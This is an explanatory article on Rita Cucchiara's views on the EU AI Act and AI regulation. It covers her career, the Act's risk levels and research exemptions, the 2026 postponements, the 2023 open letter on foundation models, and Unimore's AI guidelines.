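# Rita Cucchiara's public commentary on the EU AI Act and AI regulation

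## Who Rita Cucchiara is and how the AI Act works

Rita Cucchiara is an Italian computer scientist who works on computer vision, the branch of AI that extracts information from images and video. She has been rector of the University of Modena and Reggio Emilia (Unimore) since 1 November 2025 and has advised Italian governments on AI since 2018. In interviews and texts she has signed, she supports European rules on AI, including the AI Act, the European Union's general law on the subject. She also says that rules must come with investment, training and home-grown production of AI.

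### Career and interests

Most of the public facts about her career come from two CVs. The older, *Rita Cucchiara Curriculum Vitae*, is dated 12 October 2023 and is on the website of the Italian prime minister's office (Presidenza del Consiglio dei Ministri). The newer and longer one, dated 13 March 2025, is on Unimore's website. A CV is good evidence of which posts someone held and when, but weaker evidence of how much influence they had in them.

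She graduated in electronic engineering at Bologna in 1989, took a doctorate there, taught at Ferrara and moved to Modena in 1998, where she became a full professor in 2005. Neither CV lists any legal training. By March 2025 she had co-written more than 600 scientific papers and had over 31,000 citations on Google Scholar. She was a general chair of CVPR 2024, a leading conference in her field. Her research ranges from human behaviour in video, including biometrics and surveillance, to systems that turn images into text and text into images.

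In 2000 she took charge of AImageLab, Unimore's computer-vision and machine-learning laboratory, which had more than 60 researchers, teachers and students by March 2025. From 2018 to 2021 she also directed the national AI laboratory of CINI, the consortium through which Italian universities pool their computer science research. According to her Unimore CV, the CINI laboratory coordinated 55 universities and more than 1,000 members. The laboratory began with the backing of the government department that coordinates Italy's intelligence services.

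Her government work started in the same period. She sat on the economic development ministry's panel of AI experts from 2018 to 2020, then coordinated the expert panel on AI for the national research programme, and she helped write Italy's national AI strategy. In 2023 and 2024 she belonged to a working group at the Chamber of Deputies on the use of AI in Parliament. The newer of her two CVs lists a collaboration since 2021 with the prime minister's office on AI and digital technologies, but the older one, on the site of the Presidenza del Consiglio dei Ministri, lists the post as a collaboration with that office's training school. Teaching civil servants is a smaller role than advising a prime minister, so the entry alone is weak evidence of influence on policy.

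Companies commission part of her research. Since 2020 the clients have included Ferrari (computer vision for people inside cars), Tetra Pak (ergonomics), Datalogic (automatic checkouts) and Prometeia, a consulting and software company that serves banks and investors. Her 2023 CV also lists Leonardo, the Italian defence and aerospace group, for work on information retrieval and the analysis of fakes. Her laboratory has had a joint programme with the chipmaker NVIDIA since 2020, and she has written papers with researchers at Meta and Amazon. She co-founded a university start-up, GoatAI, and joined Prometeia's board of directors in 2021.

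Both CVs list her work with ABIFormazione, the training company of the Italian Banking Association, on proposals to amend the AI Act. The older CV dates this work to 2021, the year the European Commission proposed the Act, and the newer one lists it as continuing in 2025. Neither describes the proposals. Banks had a clear stake in the Act because it treats credit scoring as a high-risk use.

Cucchiara has therefore worked with companies that the rules affect. Her laboratory has also received the kind of investment in European AI that she calls for, through several EU and national projects. None of this shows that a client shaped her opinions.

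*Rita Cucchiara sarà la prossima Rettrice Unimore* (2025), an article in the university's magazine focusUnimore, reports that she won the second round of the rector's election by 565.3 weighted votes to 547.8 for Tommaso Fabbri. Her term runs to 2031, and she is the first woman to hold the office in the university's nearly 850 years. After 1 November 2025, she therefore also speaks about the Act as the head of an institution that must comply with it.

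### Risk levels, providers and deployers

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, bases most of its duties on what people use a system for. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, describes four levels of risk. The law bans practices at the highest level, and since amendments in 2026 there have been nine of these. One is social scoring, in which an authority or company rates people on their behaviour and treats them worse as a result. The next level is high-risk uses, such as software that sorts job applicants' CVs, which the law allows under conditions. *L'Unione europea e l'intelligenza artificiale* (Carlone, 2025), a briefing for the regional council of Umbria, gives examples of the two lower levels. Chatbots are limited-risk, so users must be able to learn that they are dealing with a machine. The Act sets no requirements for spam filters, which carry minimal risk.

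The same software can fall into different risk levels depending on how it is used. A program that ranks texts by relevance is subject to few obligations when a shop uses it to sort search results, but many when an employer uses it to rank job applicants.

An AI system can count as high-risk in two ways, which now have different deadlines. The first covers AI components in products already regulated by other EU safety law, such as surgical robots. The second covers uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment, education, credit, policing and the remote identification of people by their faces or bodies. Both kinds of system need risk management throughout their life, controls on their data, technical documentation, human oversight, and adequate accuracy and security. Fines can reach €15 million for breaking these rules and €35 million for a banned practice, with higher ceilings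 for large companies. The Act sets separate duties for general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots.

Most of the duties fall on the provider, which develops a system or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The definition in the European Commission's *Article 3* includes public authorities and any "other body", so a university can be a provider. The deployer, which has fewer duties, is whoever uses the system in their own professional work. A firm that writes CV-sorting software is its provider, and an employer that uses it to sort applications is the deployer. One organisation can be both. If a university's engineers build a system to mark exams and its teachers then use it, the university has put a high-risk system into service for itself.

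### The research exemption and where it ends

The most important parts of the Act for a university laboratory may be Articles 2(6) and 2(8), which *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (2024) sets out side by side. Article 2(6) excludes any system or model that its makers built and put into service with scientific research and development as its "sole purpose". Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development work on any system, including commercial ones, until that system reaches the market or goes into service. Lawmakers included these exclusions because the Act should respect the freedom of science and not undermine research, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 25*.

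Article 2(6) applies only when research is the "sole" purpose, so it does not cover a model that a laboratory builds partly for a company's product. Article 2(8) still exempts the work before launch, except for tests in real-world conditions. The Act also covers an ordinary AI product that a scientist uses at work, because the end of the recital, as artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces it, keeps any other AI system used for research within its scope.

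The research exemption is less clear once researchers publish a system. Wernick and Meding (2025), in *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms*, argue that publication may end the exemption. Article 2(6) mentions putting a system into service but not placing it on the market, and the Act's definition of market supply includes supply free of charge. Major machine-learning conferences encourage authors to release their code and models, usually on public platforms such as GitHub or Hugging Face. Uploading a system could therefore count as placing it on the market and make its authors providers, with the same obligations as a large company. Wernick and Meding add that researchers with private partners will find it hard to tell in advance when their work stops being purely scientific.

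Wernick and Meding also quote the European Commission and the legal scholar Alessandro Mantelero, who both take a more relaxed view. The Commission says the Act does not affect research before a system goes on the market or into operation. This does not fully answer the objection, which is about whether uploading a system already puts it on the market. A better reply is that the definition requires supply "in the course of a commercial activity". A university group that posts a model beside a paper and sells nothing can reasonably argue that it falls outside this definition, although Wernick and Meding point out that the meaning of the phrase is unsettled. Article 2(12) also exempts systems under free and open-source licences, unless they are high-risk, banned or subject to the transparency rules.

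So the exposure is probably narrower than the paper's title suggests, but it is still real for a vision laboratory. Wernick and Meding's examples of research close to the banned practices include a well-known face dataset, and a laboratory such as AImageLab does commissioned work for companies as well as academic research. The 2026 amendments changed other parts of Article 2 but not its two research paragraphs.

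### The timetable in December 2026

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its parts apply in stages. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the most demanding parts (in EU usage, an omnibus is a law that amends several others at once). The omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the rules for Annex III uses would have started to apply. It delayed those rules by sixteen months and the rules for AI inside regulated products by a year. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the sequence below, and its dates match the text of the omnibus.

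| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, AI literacy and the first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on general-purpose AI models; national and EU supervisory bodies |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, including transparency; enforcement begins |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI that makes non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material; end of the grace period for marking AI-generated content, for systems already on the market before August 2026 |
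| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for each member state to have a regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting for testing new systems |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for Annex III uses (previously 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products (previously 2 August 2027) |

As of early December 2026, the bans are in force, including the one that began this month. A company that sells CV-sorting software in the EU does not yet have to meet the high-risk requirements. People who commented on the Act in 2024 or early 2025, including Cucchiara, assumed the earlier dates.

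The main cause of the delay was late preparation. Providers were supposed to have harmonised standards, technical specifications that give anyone who follows them a presumption of compliance. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard only in October 2026. Many member states were also slow to set up their supervisory authorities.

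Besides allowing more time, the omnibus narrowed the definition of a safety component, which decides whether some products count as high-risk, and moved machinery largely under separate rules. It also softened the duty on AI literacy. The original text required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of knowledge, but now they must support the development of that knowledge.

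Italy also has its own AI law, no. 132 of 23 September 2025, in force since 10 October 2025. It is subordinate to the AI Act, which applies directly in every member state. The Italian law adds national principles for fields such as health care, work and justice, creates a criminal offence for harmful deepfakes, and names the Agency for Digital Italy and the National Cybersecurity Agency as the country's AI authorities.

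### What kinds of source record her views

Texts that Cucchiara wrote alone are the best evidence of her views on regulation, because both the argument and the wording are hers. A letter she signed with many others shows that she was willing to endorse its demands at the time, but not which sentences she drafted or whether she would have made a given point as strongly on her own.

Interviews quote her directly, but a journalist chose the questions and usually cut the answers. Where a reporter only paraphrases her, the reporter may have chosen even the verb, and a fine distinction, such as that between "rules" and "this regulation", may have been lost. The CVs and conference programmes contain even less detail. Her Unimore CV lists a lecture at the University of Bologna on 8 October 2024 about the European approach to regulating AI, but doesn't include what she argued.

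## Her signed texts on regulation, 2022 and 2023

Cucchiara wrote about the AI Act while the EU was still negotiating it. She was the sole author of a 2022 article for a labour-law journal and of a memorandum to the Italian Parliament in November 2023. Later that month she signed an open letter with more than 300 other people. Only the letter contains a specific request about the Act's text.

### The 2022 article and its reading of the draft

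In *Presente e futuro dell'intelligenza artificiale*, published in the journal *Lavoro Diritti Europa*, Cucchiara (2022) described how AI was changing work and industry. The article followed a conference in Modena that June on AI, business and European regulation. The article discussed regulation only in one long sentence in the introduction and a few later remarks.

In that sentence she compares three approaches. The American one, she writes, began in private companies and aims at maximum economic output, using data from the web and social media. The Chinese one began under the control of state companies. The European one puts the rights of individuals and society first and regulates AI models, a step she calls quite new in computing. It also distinguishes "high-risk" services from services that support industrial production or use non-sensitive data. In a footnote she cites the April 2021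 proposal for the AI Act.

The comparison is rough. China's binding rules on recommendation algorithms had been in force since March 2022, so regulation was not unique to Europe even then. The 2021 proposal regulated systems according to their use and set no separate duties for general-purpose models, so her phrase about regulating models fits the final Act better than the draft she was citing.

A manufacturer might rely on her distinction between high-risk services and industrial support, so it should be tested more closely. Florim, which makes ceramic tiles, is one of the companies she lists as working with her laboratory in 2022. She does not describe the project, so the following example is invented. A camera above a production line photographs each tile, and software rejects the cracked ones. The system supports production and uses no personal data. It is neither a safety component nor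 one of the uses in Annex III, so the high-risk rules do not apply, and her distinction gives the correct result in this case.

If the company mounts the same camera on a tile press and trains the software to stop the press when a hand comes too close, the system becomes a safety component of a machine, even though it still supports production and need not identify anyone. Under both the 2021 draft and the Act of 2024, such a component was high-risk if EU product law covered the machine and required an outside body to assess it. Since the 2026 omnibus, most of the company's duties would come from the separate machinery rules. Either way, the company has obligations that the first camera did not bring, and it would not have learned of them from Cucchiara's line.

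Finally, the company buys software that ranks job applicants. Recruitment is on the Annex III list, so this system is high-risk even though a tile manufacturer is using it. It would be high-risk even if it ranked people only on their degrees and past jobs, without using the sensitive data that EU data-protection law specially protects, such as health, religion and ethnic origin. In all three cases, the system's purpose determines its classification. Cucchiara was introducing an article about industry and hardly offering a legal test, but anyone who used her sentence as one would misclassify the press camera.

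Companies increasingly adapt large pre-trained models to their own tasks. Those who adopt such a model, Cucchiara writes further on, do not know how fair or biased it is. She doesn't accept that these systems are truly black boxes. In her view, they are hard but not impossible to explain, with up to billions of parameters, and the difficulty is that the end user cannot always follow what they do. She drew no legal conclusion from this in 2022, but the point matters more than her earlier ones for what she signed a year later.

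She says that AI should operate within limits set by "awareness and regulation", and that Europe has a central role in making AI socially acceptable. As an example of work on transparent AI in finance, she cites a validation project by Prometeia, on whose board she sat. At the end, she says Italy needs training, research, awareness, freedom from prejudice, curiosity, investment and public-private cooperation, but she does not list regulation.

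### The memorandum to the Labour Committee

*Intelligenza Artificiale e mondo del lavoro nel tempo della AI-based Economy* is Cucchiara's memorandum to the Labour Committee of the Chamber of Deputies for its inquiry into generative AI and work. She dated it 15 November 2023, the day before her hearing, but in a footnote she mentions the upheaval on OpenAI's board, which became world news when the board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November. She almost certainly revised at least that note after the hearing.

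She writes that some fears about AI "are real in the absence of forms of regulation". These fears are of excessive control over information and knowledge, a lack of transparency about how people use the technology, and manipulation, now that machines converse so well. She considers them real because a very powerful technology is largely in the hands of a few and used by many. She presents the AI Act, the G7's Hiroshima process and the Bletchley Park declaration as responses to a real need to understand and regulate AI's effects. In her conclusions she adds cybersecurity and the concentration of power as concrete risks, which she says Europe and other countries must resolve together.

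This is the clearest support for regulation in anything she wrote alone in these two years, but it is general. She mentions the AI Act once, proposes no amendment, and takes no position on whether it should bind the makers of large models, the main dispute in Brussels that month.

Cucchiara complains that discussions of AI often lack the technical grounding they should have and treat an "intelligent" machine as a new biological species, when it is a product of human science and engineering. She explains that some systems learn from examples labelled by human experts, while others adjust their own parameters without labels. In both cases, she says, engineers and experts in the field decide on the architecture, the data and the function to optimise. She does not draw the legal conclusion that someone can therefore always be held responsible.

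Her account of earlier technology debates is less convincing. She remembers those on the cloud, big data and connected devices as generally constructive, in contrast to the alarm over AI, and writes that for a decade nobody showed fear or prejudice about digital technology. Yet the EU adopted its General Data Protection Regulation in 2016, after years of argument about what companies did with personal data.

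Cucchiara wants Italy to develop its own AI systems for the country's language, law and culture. Above all, she wants them to be human-centred, trustworthy, responsible "and certified as such", but she does not say who would certify them or against what standard. The Act requires only high-risk systems to pass a conformity assessment, which the provider carries out itself for most Annex III uses, and it offers no general certificate of trustworthiness. Cucchiara also notes that language models used on their own cannot, by their nature, guarantee certain things, such as respect for sources, but that a purpose-built interface around the model can help.

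She writes that Italian firms are coming to understand that their greatest risk with AI is "non-adoption". She adds the risk of "non-production", meaning a failure to build AI in-house, which would make them lose know-how and competitiveness. She uses "risk" to mean commercial loss, whereas the Act's risk levels concern harm to people's health, safety and rights. Both kinds of risk can exist together, since automating recruitment may keep a company from losing business and still cause an applicant to miss out on a job.

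She gives no figures for this claim, but other witnesses gave it some support. The IT company Engineering put the share of small and medium firms that had integrated AI at just over 6 per cent, according to the committee's final report, *Indagine conoscitiva sul rapporto tra intelligenza artificiale e mondo del lavoro* (Camera dei deputati, 2025). Engineering sells AI services, so it had an interest in making this point. Dagnino (2024) reviewed the hearings in *Intelligenza artificiale e mercati del lavoro*, written for CNEL, Italy's advisory council on the economy and labour. He found that many witnesses feared slow adoption by small firms would hold the country back, and that Italy's lack of major companies investing in AI left it dependent on foreign technology. He cites the hearings of Cucchiara, the union CGIL and the industry association Adra on common efforts at EU level.

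In the memorandum, she mostly asks for money and training: investment in proprietary systems, joint projects along supply chains, tax relief for companies that train staff, and more university teachers. She also says that cooperation between people and AI must be regulated, transparent and reliable, "but above all" efficient.

The Camera dei deputati's summary of her committee hearing on 16 November says that she recalled the need to regulate language models, while noting that they make production and workers' lives more efficient. This statement is not in the memorandum, which the rest of the summary follows closely, including her warning that mid-level jobs are at real risk. A clerk may have chosen the verb *disciplinare* (to regulate or bring under rules), but the summary is the only record that she called for rules on these models in particular before she signed the open letter.

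### The open letter and the three governments

By then the negotiations in Brussels had become difficult because of a dispute over foundation models, the large models that other companies build on. The European Parliament wanted binding duties on them. The law firm Taylor Wessing's note *AI Act at risk* (2023) describes how Germany, France and Italy turned against this in November under pressure from their domestic AI companies. The European Commission offered a weaker compromise that kept stricter rules for more powerful models.

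Italy, France and Germany set out their position in a non-paper, an informal document for negotiators, titled *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023). They welcomed the Act and accepted that AI systems need comprehensive regulation, but they objected to regulating the models. iTnews Asia's *Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation* quotes the central sentence, that the Act "regulates the application of AI and not the technology as such". A model can write advertising copy or sort patients in an emergency ward, and on this view the danger comes from the second use, which the Act already covers. The governments also opposed "un-tested norms" and wanted a framework in which European companies could compete.

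France, Germany and Italy proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for foundation models. According to Agence Europe's *France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules on foundation models*, developers would publish data sheets describing each model, its intended uses and the results of bias studies, and a European body would draw up guidelines. There would be no sanctions at first, but Euronews' *EU AI Act* (2023) reports that the governments left room to add them later if companies broke the code. They also rejected Parliament's idea of initially binding only the largest providers, most of them American. They argued that the apparent advantage to smaller European firms of being exempt might be offset by a loss of customer trust.

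On 26 November the scientists replied with *Lettera aperta della comunità scientifica per la regolamentazione dei modelli generativi*, which does not name the non-paper. The letter first describes an industry in which a few large companies, mostly outside Europe, train generative models and many smaller companies turn them into products for schools, hospitals or offices. The models are known to produce biased output and unpredictable errors that nobody can easily explain, and their developers disclose little about the training data.

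The signatories argue that if the Act put no duties on the model makers, the whole responsibility for compliance would fall on the small European firms that build on their models. Those firms do not control the models, so they cannot guarantee that they are robust, transparent or reliable. Rules "upstream" would make the few large developers share the responsibility and supply the information that everyone else needs. The signatories say experience has amply shown that model cards (short published descriptions of a model) and voluntary codes are not enough, because nobody can impose a penalty for ignoring them, but they give no example. They ask the Italian government to "continue" working for clear rules on generative models, although it had just come out against them. They want these rules to be "lean but certain".

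A company with twenty employees might build software that ranks job applicants using an American language model. As the provider of a high-risk system, it must document its data and show that the system is accurate. It can test the output, for example by changing the names on otherwise identical CVs, and reject a model that does badly. But it cannot describe training data it has never seen, or correct a bias at its source. The signatories' argument is strong for this company but weaker for a small firm whose product suggests recipes, because the Act imposes few obligations on that firm anyway.

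Both sides said they were protecting European business. The governments had in mind companies that might train large models and would have to bear the cost of rules on them, while the signatories had in mind the far more numerous companies that buy or borrow models. Cucchiara had reason to care about both. In her memorandum she wants Italian firms to produce AI as well as use it, and she praises Italian and European work on large models for finance. A domestic producer of such models would come under the upstream rules she endorsed eleven days later, but she does not discuss this in any of the three texts. "Lean" rules may be a way of reconciling the two aims, although nothing shows that the word was hers.

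Her name is seventeenth among the individual signatories, after Yoshua Bengio, a deep-learning pioneer, and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist. Nine organisations also signed, including two she had once led, CVPL (the Italian computer-vision association) and the CINI laboratory. She may be near the top because she signed early or because the organisers wanted well-known names first, but her position does not mean that she drafted any of the text. The list also includes students, journalists and a professor of botany. Such letters often spread from colleague to colleague. Malizia circulated a similar appeal, addressed to EU legislators, on an Italian research mailing list and invited colleagues to sign if they agreed and to pass it on.

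Her signature is therefore better evidence that she supported the letter's main demand than that she agreed with its individual phrases. For example, the letter refers to "existential risks" to democracy, science and work, but about ten days earlier Cucchiara had complained about abstract debates and irrational fears, so it would be unsafe to attribute that phrase to her. Other parts match what she had said elsewhere: adopters cannot know the biases of a pre-trained model (her 2022 article), too few companies hold power (her memorandum), and language models need rules (the committee's summary). The signature is the only evidence that she rejected voluntary codes.

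On 6 December the first signatory, Fosca Giannotti of the Scuola Normale Superiore in Pisa, told the same committee, in its paraphrase, that codes of conduct were needed for training language models so that big corporations did not decide everything. The paraphrase leaves her position unclear, because she may have meant binding codes. Cultural organisations also put pressure on the Italian government. In FIMI's *Appello delle industrie culturali e creative, degli autori e degli artisti* (2023), dated 4 December, they asked it to support transparency duties and wrote that self-regulation could not guarantee clear rules.

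### What the Act finally required of model makers

Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023, and the 2024 Act put binding duties on providers of general-purpose models. Under Article 53, a provider must document how it trained and tested the model and give the documentation to the authorities on request. It must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits and to meet their own obligations. It must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses a systemic risk.

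Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause across the EU. Article 51 presumes that a model is this capable if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The provider can contest the classification, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token (piece of text) in the training data. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold, while one with 400 billion parameters and the same data needs about 3.6 × 10²⁵, which is above it.

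Article 55 also requires providers above the threshold to evaluate their models, including through adversarial testing, and to assess and reduce systemic risks. They must report serious incidents and protect their models against theft and attack. The Commission can fine a provider that breaches the rules on general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

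The signatories therefore got their main demand. The duty to inform downstream companies addresses their central complaint almost directly, and it carries penalties. The three governments did not get self-regulation in place of law, but a provider can follow an approved code of practice to show that it complies. This does not prove that the letter changed the outcome, because Parliament had been asking for binding rules since June.

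The small company with the recruitment software is better off than it would have been under the governments' plan, but by less than the signatories hoped. It receives documentation but no access to the model or its training data. If the American model falls below the computing threshold, its maker has to document how it looked for bias, but Article 53 does not require the maker to remove any. The company is still the provider of a high-risk system, so from December 2027 it will be responsible for the whole product, including the part it did not build.

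## Her talks, interviews and advisory work on research and competitiveness

Since the Act was approved, Cucchiara's remarks on research and competitiveness have mostly been about what Italy needs besides a law. They come mainly from interviews and public events, where others chose the questions and often the wording. Her clearest judgment of the finished Act in these remarks is one paraphrased sentence from May 2024.

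### The Trento debate and legal certainty

On 24 May 2024, three days after the EU's member states gave the Act their final approval, Cucchiara joined a debate about it at the Trento Festival of Economics, on a panel with no obvious opponent of the law. The other speakers were Ferruccio Resta, president of the research institute Fondazione Bruno Kessler, Giorgio Metta, scientific director of the Italian Institute of Technology, and Roberto Viola, head of the European Commission's digital department. The debate started from a book Viola had written with the moderator, the journalist Luca De Biase.

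Fondazione Bruno Kessler's *Il futuro dell’IA in Europa con AI Act* (2024) reports that Cucchiara stressed that the new legislation was *una seria garanzia* (a serious guarantee) for both researchers and businesses. The phrase is the organiser's paraphrase and appears without quotation marks. The English version, *The Future of the AI in Europe with the AI Act* (2024), has the same phrase, as does a press release of the same day, Provincia autonoma di Trento's *Il futuro dell'IA in Europa con AI Act* (2024). The press release's text is almost identical, so the three pages count as one source. No recording of the debate appears to be public.

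The account does not give her reasons. Her claim is slightly unusual, since supporters of the Act more often present it as a guarantee for the public. Resta, for instance, spoke of protecting users. The explanation below is one way her claim could be true, but she may have had something else in mind.

Suppose a university laboratory and a ten-person company build software to help schools choose between applicants. Without a common law, they might face different demands in Modena, Lyon and Kraków, and any national parliament could ban the product after they had paid for it. Under the Act, they can work out before writing any code that this use is high-risk, keep the right records from the start, and settle in their contract which of them is the provider. The laboratory also knows that most work before launch falls under the research exemption. For a small company, the maximum fine for breaking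 the high-risk rules is €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover, whichever is lower. With a turnover of €2 million, that is €60,000.

The argument depends on the law being clear, and Capacci, Galli and colleagues (2024) had denied this three months earlier in *Il nuovo regolamento europeo sull'IA*. They accept that AI needs some regulation, but they describe the Act as long, tortuous and full of ambiguities, more like a law that delegates the details to others. Later events partly supported their criticism. The technical standards came late, and so did the decision to postpone the main high-risk deadline. A company that had paid consultants to prepare it for August 2026 had spent the money sixteen months earlier than necessary. The guarantee was therefore weaker in practice than the Trento phrase suggests, although the school software was high-risk throughout.

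Two other events add little because their programmes do not include the text of Cucchiara's remarks. Unimore's *Presentazione del libro Intelligenza artificiale. Quali regole?* (2024) lists her and the private-law professor Andrea Mora as discussants of a book on AI rules by the legal scholar Giusella Finocchiaro, in Reggio Emilia on 22 April 2024. A programme from the Accademia Militare di Modena (2026) schedules her for a twenty-minute lecture on 19 May 2026, in a series whose themes included security and the ethical effects of AI.

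### Open models, computing power and salaries

The fullest statement of her views on competitiveness is an interview with the national newspaper *La Repubblica* in April 2026. Her laboratory, AImageLab, published an English summary, *Rita Cucchiara's Interview on La Repubblica* (2026), which quotes several of her answers and paraphrases the rest. "We do not compete with OpenAI or large language models," she says. Her university instead adapts open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, to specific problems in manufacturing or finance. The summary mentions ethics and privacy but not the AI Act. It is a short text written to publicise the laboratory, so the omission is poor evidence that she avoided the subject.

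Her approach would exempt most Italian companies from the duties on model makers. Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, someone who modifies a general-purpose model normally becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If a 70-billion-parameter model took 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, the threshold is 2.1 × 10²⁴. Training it further on a billion tokens of factory manuals takes about 4.2 × 10²⁰ operations, one five-thousandth of the threshold. The finished product can still be high-risk if the factory uses it to assess workers.

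The duty to inform smaller companies, which she and the other signatories had sought in the 2023 open letter, does not apply to most makers of free and open-source models. A company that follows her advice can examine and alter the model itself, which it cannot do with a closed service, but it may have less right to know how its maker tested it. The laboratory's summary does not address this drawback.

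In the same interview, as AImageLab paraphrases it, she warned that relying on external technologies could weaken Europe and called for investment in infrastructure, research and talent. Her example of shared infrastructure is Unimore's AI Center, which gives researchers and companies access to graphics processors, the chips that do most AI computing. The university set up the centre with the American chipmaker NVIDIA. The local news site Reggionline reports that Unimore also signed an agreement with AMD, another American chipmaker, at the centre's opening. A Unimore programme lists her, as rector, giving a welcome on a day when OpenAI staff were to train the university's researchers to use OpenAI's tools.

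This is consistent with her warning, because very few companies sell advanced chips to European laboratories. But it does suggest that she is not asking Europe to do without American suppliers. Open models reduce the dependence in one respect, because a company that has downloaded a model can keep using it if the maker raises its prices or withdraws its service. To get a better model, the company still has to wait for the maker to release one or find another maker.

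Cucchiara attributes the loss of researchers to pay. "It is not a problem of vocation, but of salaries," she says in the interview, and the summary adds that people with doctorates often find much better offers abroad. She returned to the subject in June at Forum PA, a conference on public administration. Bologna 2000's *La Rettrice Unimore porta l'intelligenza artificiale dentro l'alleanza tra università* (2026) quotes her as saying that Italy must work to use AI responsibly "and, at the same time, to produce it". She added that Italian research must offer doctoral students and researchers better conditions, to keep them in the country and bring back those who have left. She also said that Fondazione FAIR, an AI research foundation that Italy created with its post-pandemic recovery funds, could be a point of reference for universities, companies and the financial system once those funds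 end.

In that statement, "responsibly" is her only reference to limits on AI. Topics were divided similarly at the AI Center's opening. Reggionline quotes her on the center's 60 researchers and doctoral students, its work with local companies and advanced training, while the region's president, Michele de Pascale, said that public authorities must control the algorithms used in health care. In an earlier Reggionline interview, after her election in 2025, she spoke about making the university better known abroad, reorganising its governance and strengthening its teaching, but did not mention AI rules. A rector at an opening ceremony naturally talks about her institution, so these occasions don't show that she cares less about regulation than she did in 2023.

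### The national strategy and the university's guidelines

Her advisory work is harder to use as evidence because the resulting texts were written collectively. Festival dell'Economia's speaker biography, *Rita Cucchiara*, lists the government bodies she has worked with on AI, including the prime minister's office and the ministries MISE and MIUR. The government split MIUR in 2020 and renamed MISE in 2022, so part of the list probably describes earlier work. The biography doesn't describe her advice.

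She was one of the experts who helped write Italy's AI strategy for 2024 to 2026, which groups its measures under research, public administration, business and training. The strategy is a policy plan and creates no legal duties. There is no public record of who drafted which part, so its positions on regulation can safely be attributed only to the committee and the government that adopted it.

The guidelines that Unimore issued on 29 July 2026 are also a collective work, but she has defended them in public as rector. *Linee guida dell’Università degli studi di Modena e Reggio Emilia* (2026) takes its definition of an AI system from the Act and cites both the Act and EU data-protection law among its legal bases. The guidelines apply to students, staff and outside collaborators, and anyone who breaks them may face disciplinary action.

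They ban several uses outright, including social scoring and, except for medical or safety reasons, software that reads the emotions of students or staff. They classify as high-risk any system that assesses or admits students, monitors their behaviour during exams or selects staff. Individuals may not adopt such a system on their own. It needs legally required impact assessments, approval from the university's governing bodies and constant human oversight. The Act's requirements for these uses start only in December 2027, so Unimore has put some safeguards in place about sixteen months early.

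The guidelines are unclear about whether a lecturer could get permission to use an automatic marking system. They class software that marks work in place of the teacher as high-risk, which implies that the university could approve it, but their separate list of forbidden uses includes AI that replaces human judgement in exams, thesis assessment and staff selection.

Under the university's rules, students may not use generative AI in exams or to write their theses unless the teacher or examining committee has agreed beforehand, and they must declare how much they used it and why. Lecturers must state the rules for each course in its syllabus. Researchers may use AI to analyse data, review literature or translate if they check the results and disclose the use in the publication. They may not name an AI system as an author or enter unpublished data into tools the university has not authorised.

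All this applies to researchers as users of AI. The guidelines do not explain when a laboratory that builds a model becomes its provider, which is the harder question for AImageLab. On training, the university commits to ensuring an adequate level of AI knowledge, as the Act required before the 2026 amendment softened that duty.

Cucchiara explained the guidelines in an interview with the regional newspaper *Il Resto del Carlino*, which Zazoom's *La rettrice Rita Cucchiara* (2026) excerpted on 22 August. She says they respond "first of all" to indications from the European Commission and follow a path many Italian universities have already taken. She does not say which indications. The AI Act does not require universities to publish guidelines, and the Commission's recommendations on generative AI in research are not binding, so she may have meant either the training duty or those recommendations.

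She also denies that the guidelines "liberalise" AI, since they allow it only when the teacher considers it appropriate and consents. According to the headline, she calls it anachronistic not to use the technology. This is consistent with her 2023 warning about not adopting AI. Both times, she presents rules as a condition for using AI rather than a reason to hold back.

### Whether the Act slows European AI

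Feleppa (2026), in *AI Act, Epifani*, interviewed Stefano Epifani, president of the Fondazione per la Sostenibilità Digitale (Foundation for Digital Sustainability), on 3 August 2026, the day after most of the Act's remaining rules began to apply. The headline sums up his complaint about Brussels as "too many rules and few investments". Epifani approves of the Act's protections on transparency and high-risk uses, and sees Europe's industrial gap with the United States and China as the real problem.

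Guido Scorza, then a member of Italy's data-protection authority, spoke on a 2024 panel organised by CINI, the computer science consortium whose AI laboratory Cucchiara once directed. She was not on the panel. According to CINI's *AI Act: quali prospettive per l'Italia?* (2024), he feared that the rules would favour large companies, which can afford to comply, and that some small ones would operate outside the law for lack of resources. He also thought certification was often too slow for companies trying to get a product to market.

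A simple calculation supports his point. If documenting and testing a high-risk system costs €100,000 (an invented figure), a company with a turnover of €2 million spends 5 per cent of it, and one with a turnover of €1 billion spends 0.01 per cent. The lower cap on fines for small companies doesn't reduce this cost. The panel's chair, Daniele Nardi, added that there were still no adequate tools for checking compliance in a scientifically valid way, so a company might pay and still not know whether it complies.

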